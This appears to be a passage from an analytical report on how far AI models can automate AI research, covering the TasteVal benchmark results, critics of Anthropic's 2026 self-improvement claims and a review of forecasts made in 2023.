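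The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can rise faster than quality because the last improvements take the longest. Suppose an expert reaches 95 points after 20 hours and takes another 20 hours to reach 100. A model that reaches 100 points in 20 hours counts as twice as efficient, even though it is only five points ahead of the expert at 20 hours. Efficiency matters a great deal when compute is scarce, but rapid gains in efficiency don't mean that models are finding much better solutions.

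The experiments were also not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the problems may not have required invention. The models had a clearer weakness in judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

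Real research seldom comes with an exact score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts were not tested without the scoring rule.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, which is the hardest part of research to measure. Unlike the winner of a chess game or the running time of a program, the value of a research problem may take years to become clear. It also depends on what would have happened if the researchers had worked on something else, and nobody carries out the projects they rejected. Evaluators can instead ask a model which published papers turned out to be important, but its training data may describe their success. They can also ask experts whether they like the model's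 ideas, but experts can be wrong, especially about unusual ones.

METR tried the second approach by asking models to design new tests of AI and having its own staff score the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How far behind the models were is hard to judge without knowing how many human designs the staff would have considered useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on such open-ended tasks. Companies train models mainly on problems with checkable answers, and choosing a research direction is not that kind of problem.

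Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If AI did all of that, people could spend their time choosing directions. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the amount of choosing stays fixed. A researcher who directs twenty times as many projects has to make about twenty times as many choices, and a bad choice wastes scarce compute however well the AI carries it out.

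### What critics said about Anthropic's claims

Most of the figures on next steps, code and training speed come from Anthropic's report of June 2026, and the company had an interest in how people received them. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found in the report "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The technology analyst Michael Spencer noted that the latest very large investments in new AI companies had gone to those working on self-improvement.

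Anthropic's financial motive doesn't make its figures false, and the company published several caveats that weaken its case, including the 20% result. But it chose what to measure, used its own models as judges and decided what to publish. METR's later investigation only partly addressed these concerns because of Anthropic's redactions.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a different criticism in a thread that Willison quotes. He argued that if the company with the best model really wanted a slowdown, it would stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. In his view, Anthropic was doing the opposite, which advanced the frontier and increased its own power. Howard himself did not want a slowdown and would have preferred to open up self-improvement to everyone. His objection is to Anthropic's conduct and does not bear on its measurements. If anything,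 he assumed that using the best model does speed up research.

### Which forecasts of 2023 held up

*Managing AI Risks* made the most accurate of the 2023 claims about AI research, that AI assistants were already helping developers improve AI. The evidence at the time consisted of results like the Copilot trial. Three years later, agents could finish some research tasks that take people days.

OpenAI predicted in February 2023 that an AGI would be able to accelerate its own progress. Instead, AI began to speed up research before it reached that level, while it was still much worse than people at choosing what to work on. This makes the warning more urgent in one respect, since the feedback can begin before a company has a system that is generally smarter than people. But AI has not yet reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which is full automation of AI research.

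Hunt was wrong to suggest that a system able to improve itself without human intervention might already exist. GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes and mostly failed at new machine learning problems.

Other forecasts can't be checked yet. Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI begins in 2028. Davidson's estimate of about three years from partial to full automation applies to cognitive work across the whole economy, so results from software and AI research can't test it.
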